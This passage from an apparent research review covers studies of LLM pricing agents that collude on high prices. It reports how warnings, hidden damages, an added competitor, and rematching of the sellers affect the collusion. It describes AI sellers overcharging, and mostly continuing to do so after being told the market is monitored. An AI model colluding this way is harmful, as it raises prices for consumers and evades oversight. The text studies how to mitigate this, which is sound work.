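Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried three interventions that don't require retraining. The experiments had two sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1 and used the same two versions of the instructions as Fish and colleagues, with seven runs per condition.

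- **A warning.** The instructions added that the market was being monitored.
- **Hidden damages.** A simulated regulator reduced a seller's profits according to how far and how long it had overcharged, and how likely it was to be caught. The sellers saw only the lower profits.
- **A new competitor.** A third seller chose random prices around the old competitive price of 1.47.

The table gives the collusion index for each version of the instructions.

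| Intervention | Instructions stressing profitability | Instructions mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| New competitor | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning reduced high prices, but prices in six of seven runs stayed above the competitive level. Written prohibitions may be even less effective in other markets. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) studied language-model firms that choose how much to sell. Lee reports that a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion among these firms, while outside enforcement did.

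Damages make overcharging less profitable, whether it comes from fear, habit or a failure to experiment. Garra found no clear sign in the sellers' plans that they had noticed the regulator. A real regulator would need to estimate the competitive price to calculate the overcharge.

The new competitor had the largest effect, with prices falling below even the lower competitive level for a market that includes the random seller. It took customers from the other two sellers, so the result combines ordinary competition with any disruption of their coordination. Seven runs per condition with one model are too few to establish the size of these effects.

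#### Breaking up pairs that learned together

A regulator might instead separate algorithms that have learned to price together, by requiring firms to retrain or replace them. This looks promising for the audited Q-learners, whose high prices mostly disappeared when they met new partners. It could work even if retaliation does not sustain those prices, provided each seller's rule is suited to a particular partner. It would work worst against sellers that had learned a general form of reciprocity, because two tit-for-tat players from different pairs would cooperate from the first round.

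The benefit might also be temporary, since rematched sellers that keep learning return to high prices. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that this takes tens of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, even 20,000 rounds would take more than two years, so a regulator could gain a long period of lower prices. A firm that could retrain its software in a simulated market might shorten that period considerably.

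Separating language models makes less sense, because each model's pricing tendencies carry over to any market it enters. In Lee's experiment, replacing two of four Claude sellers with Gemini raised the average profit gain from 0.79 to 0.92, while replacing two with DeepSeek lowered it to 0.33. A regulator would need to know how a particular combination of models behaves before ordering a change.
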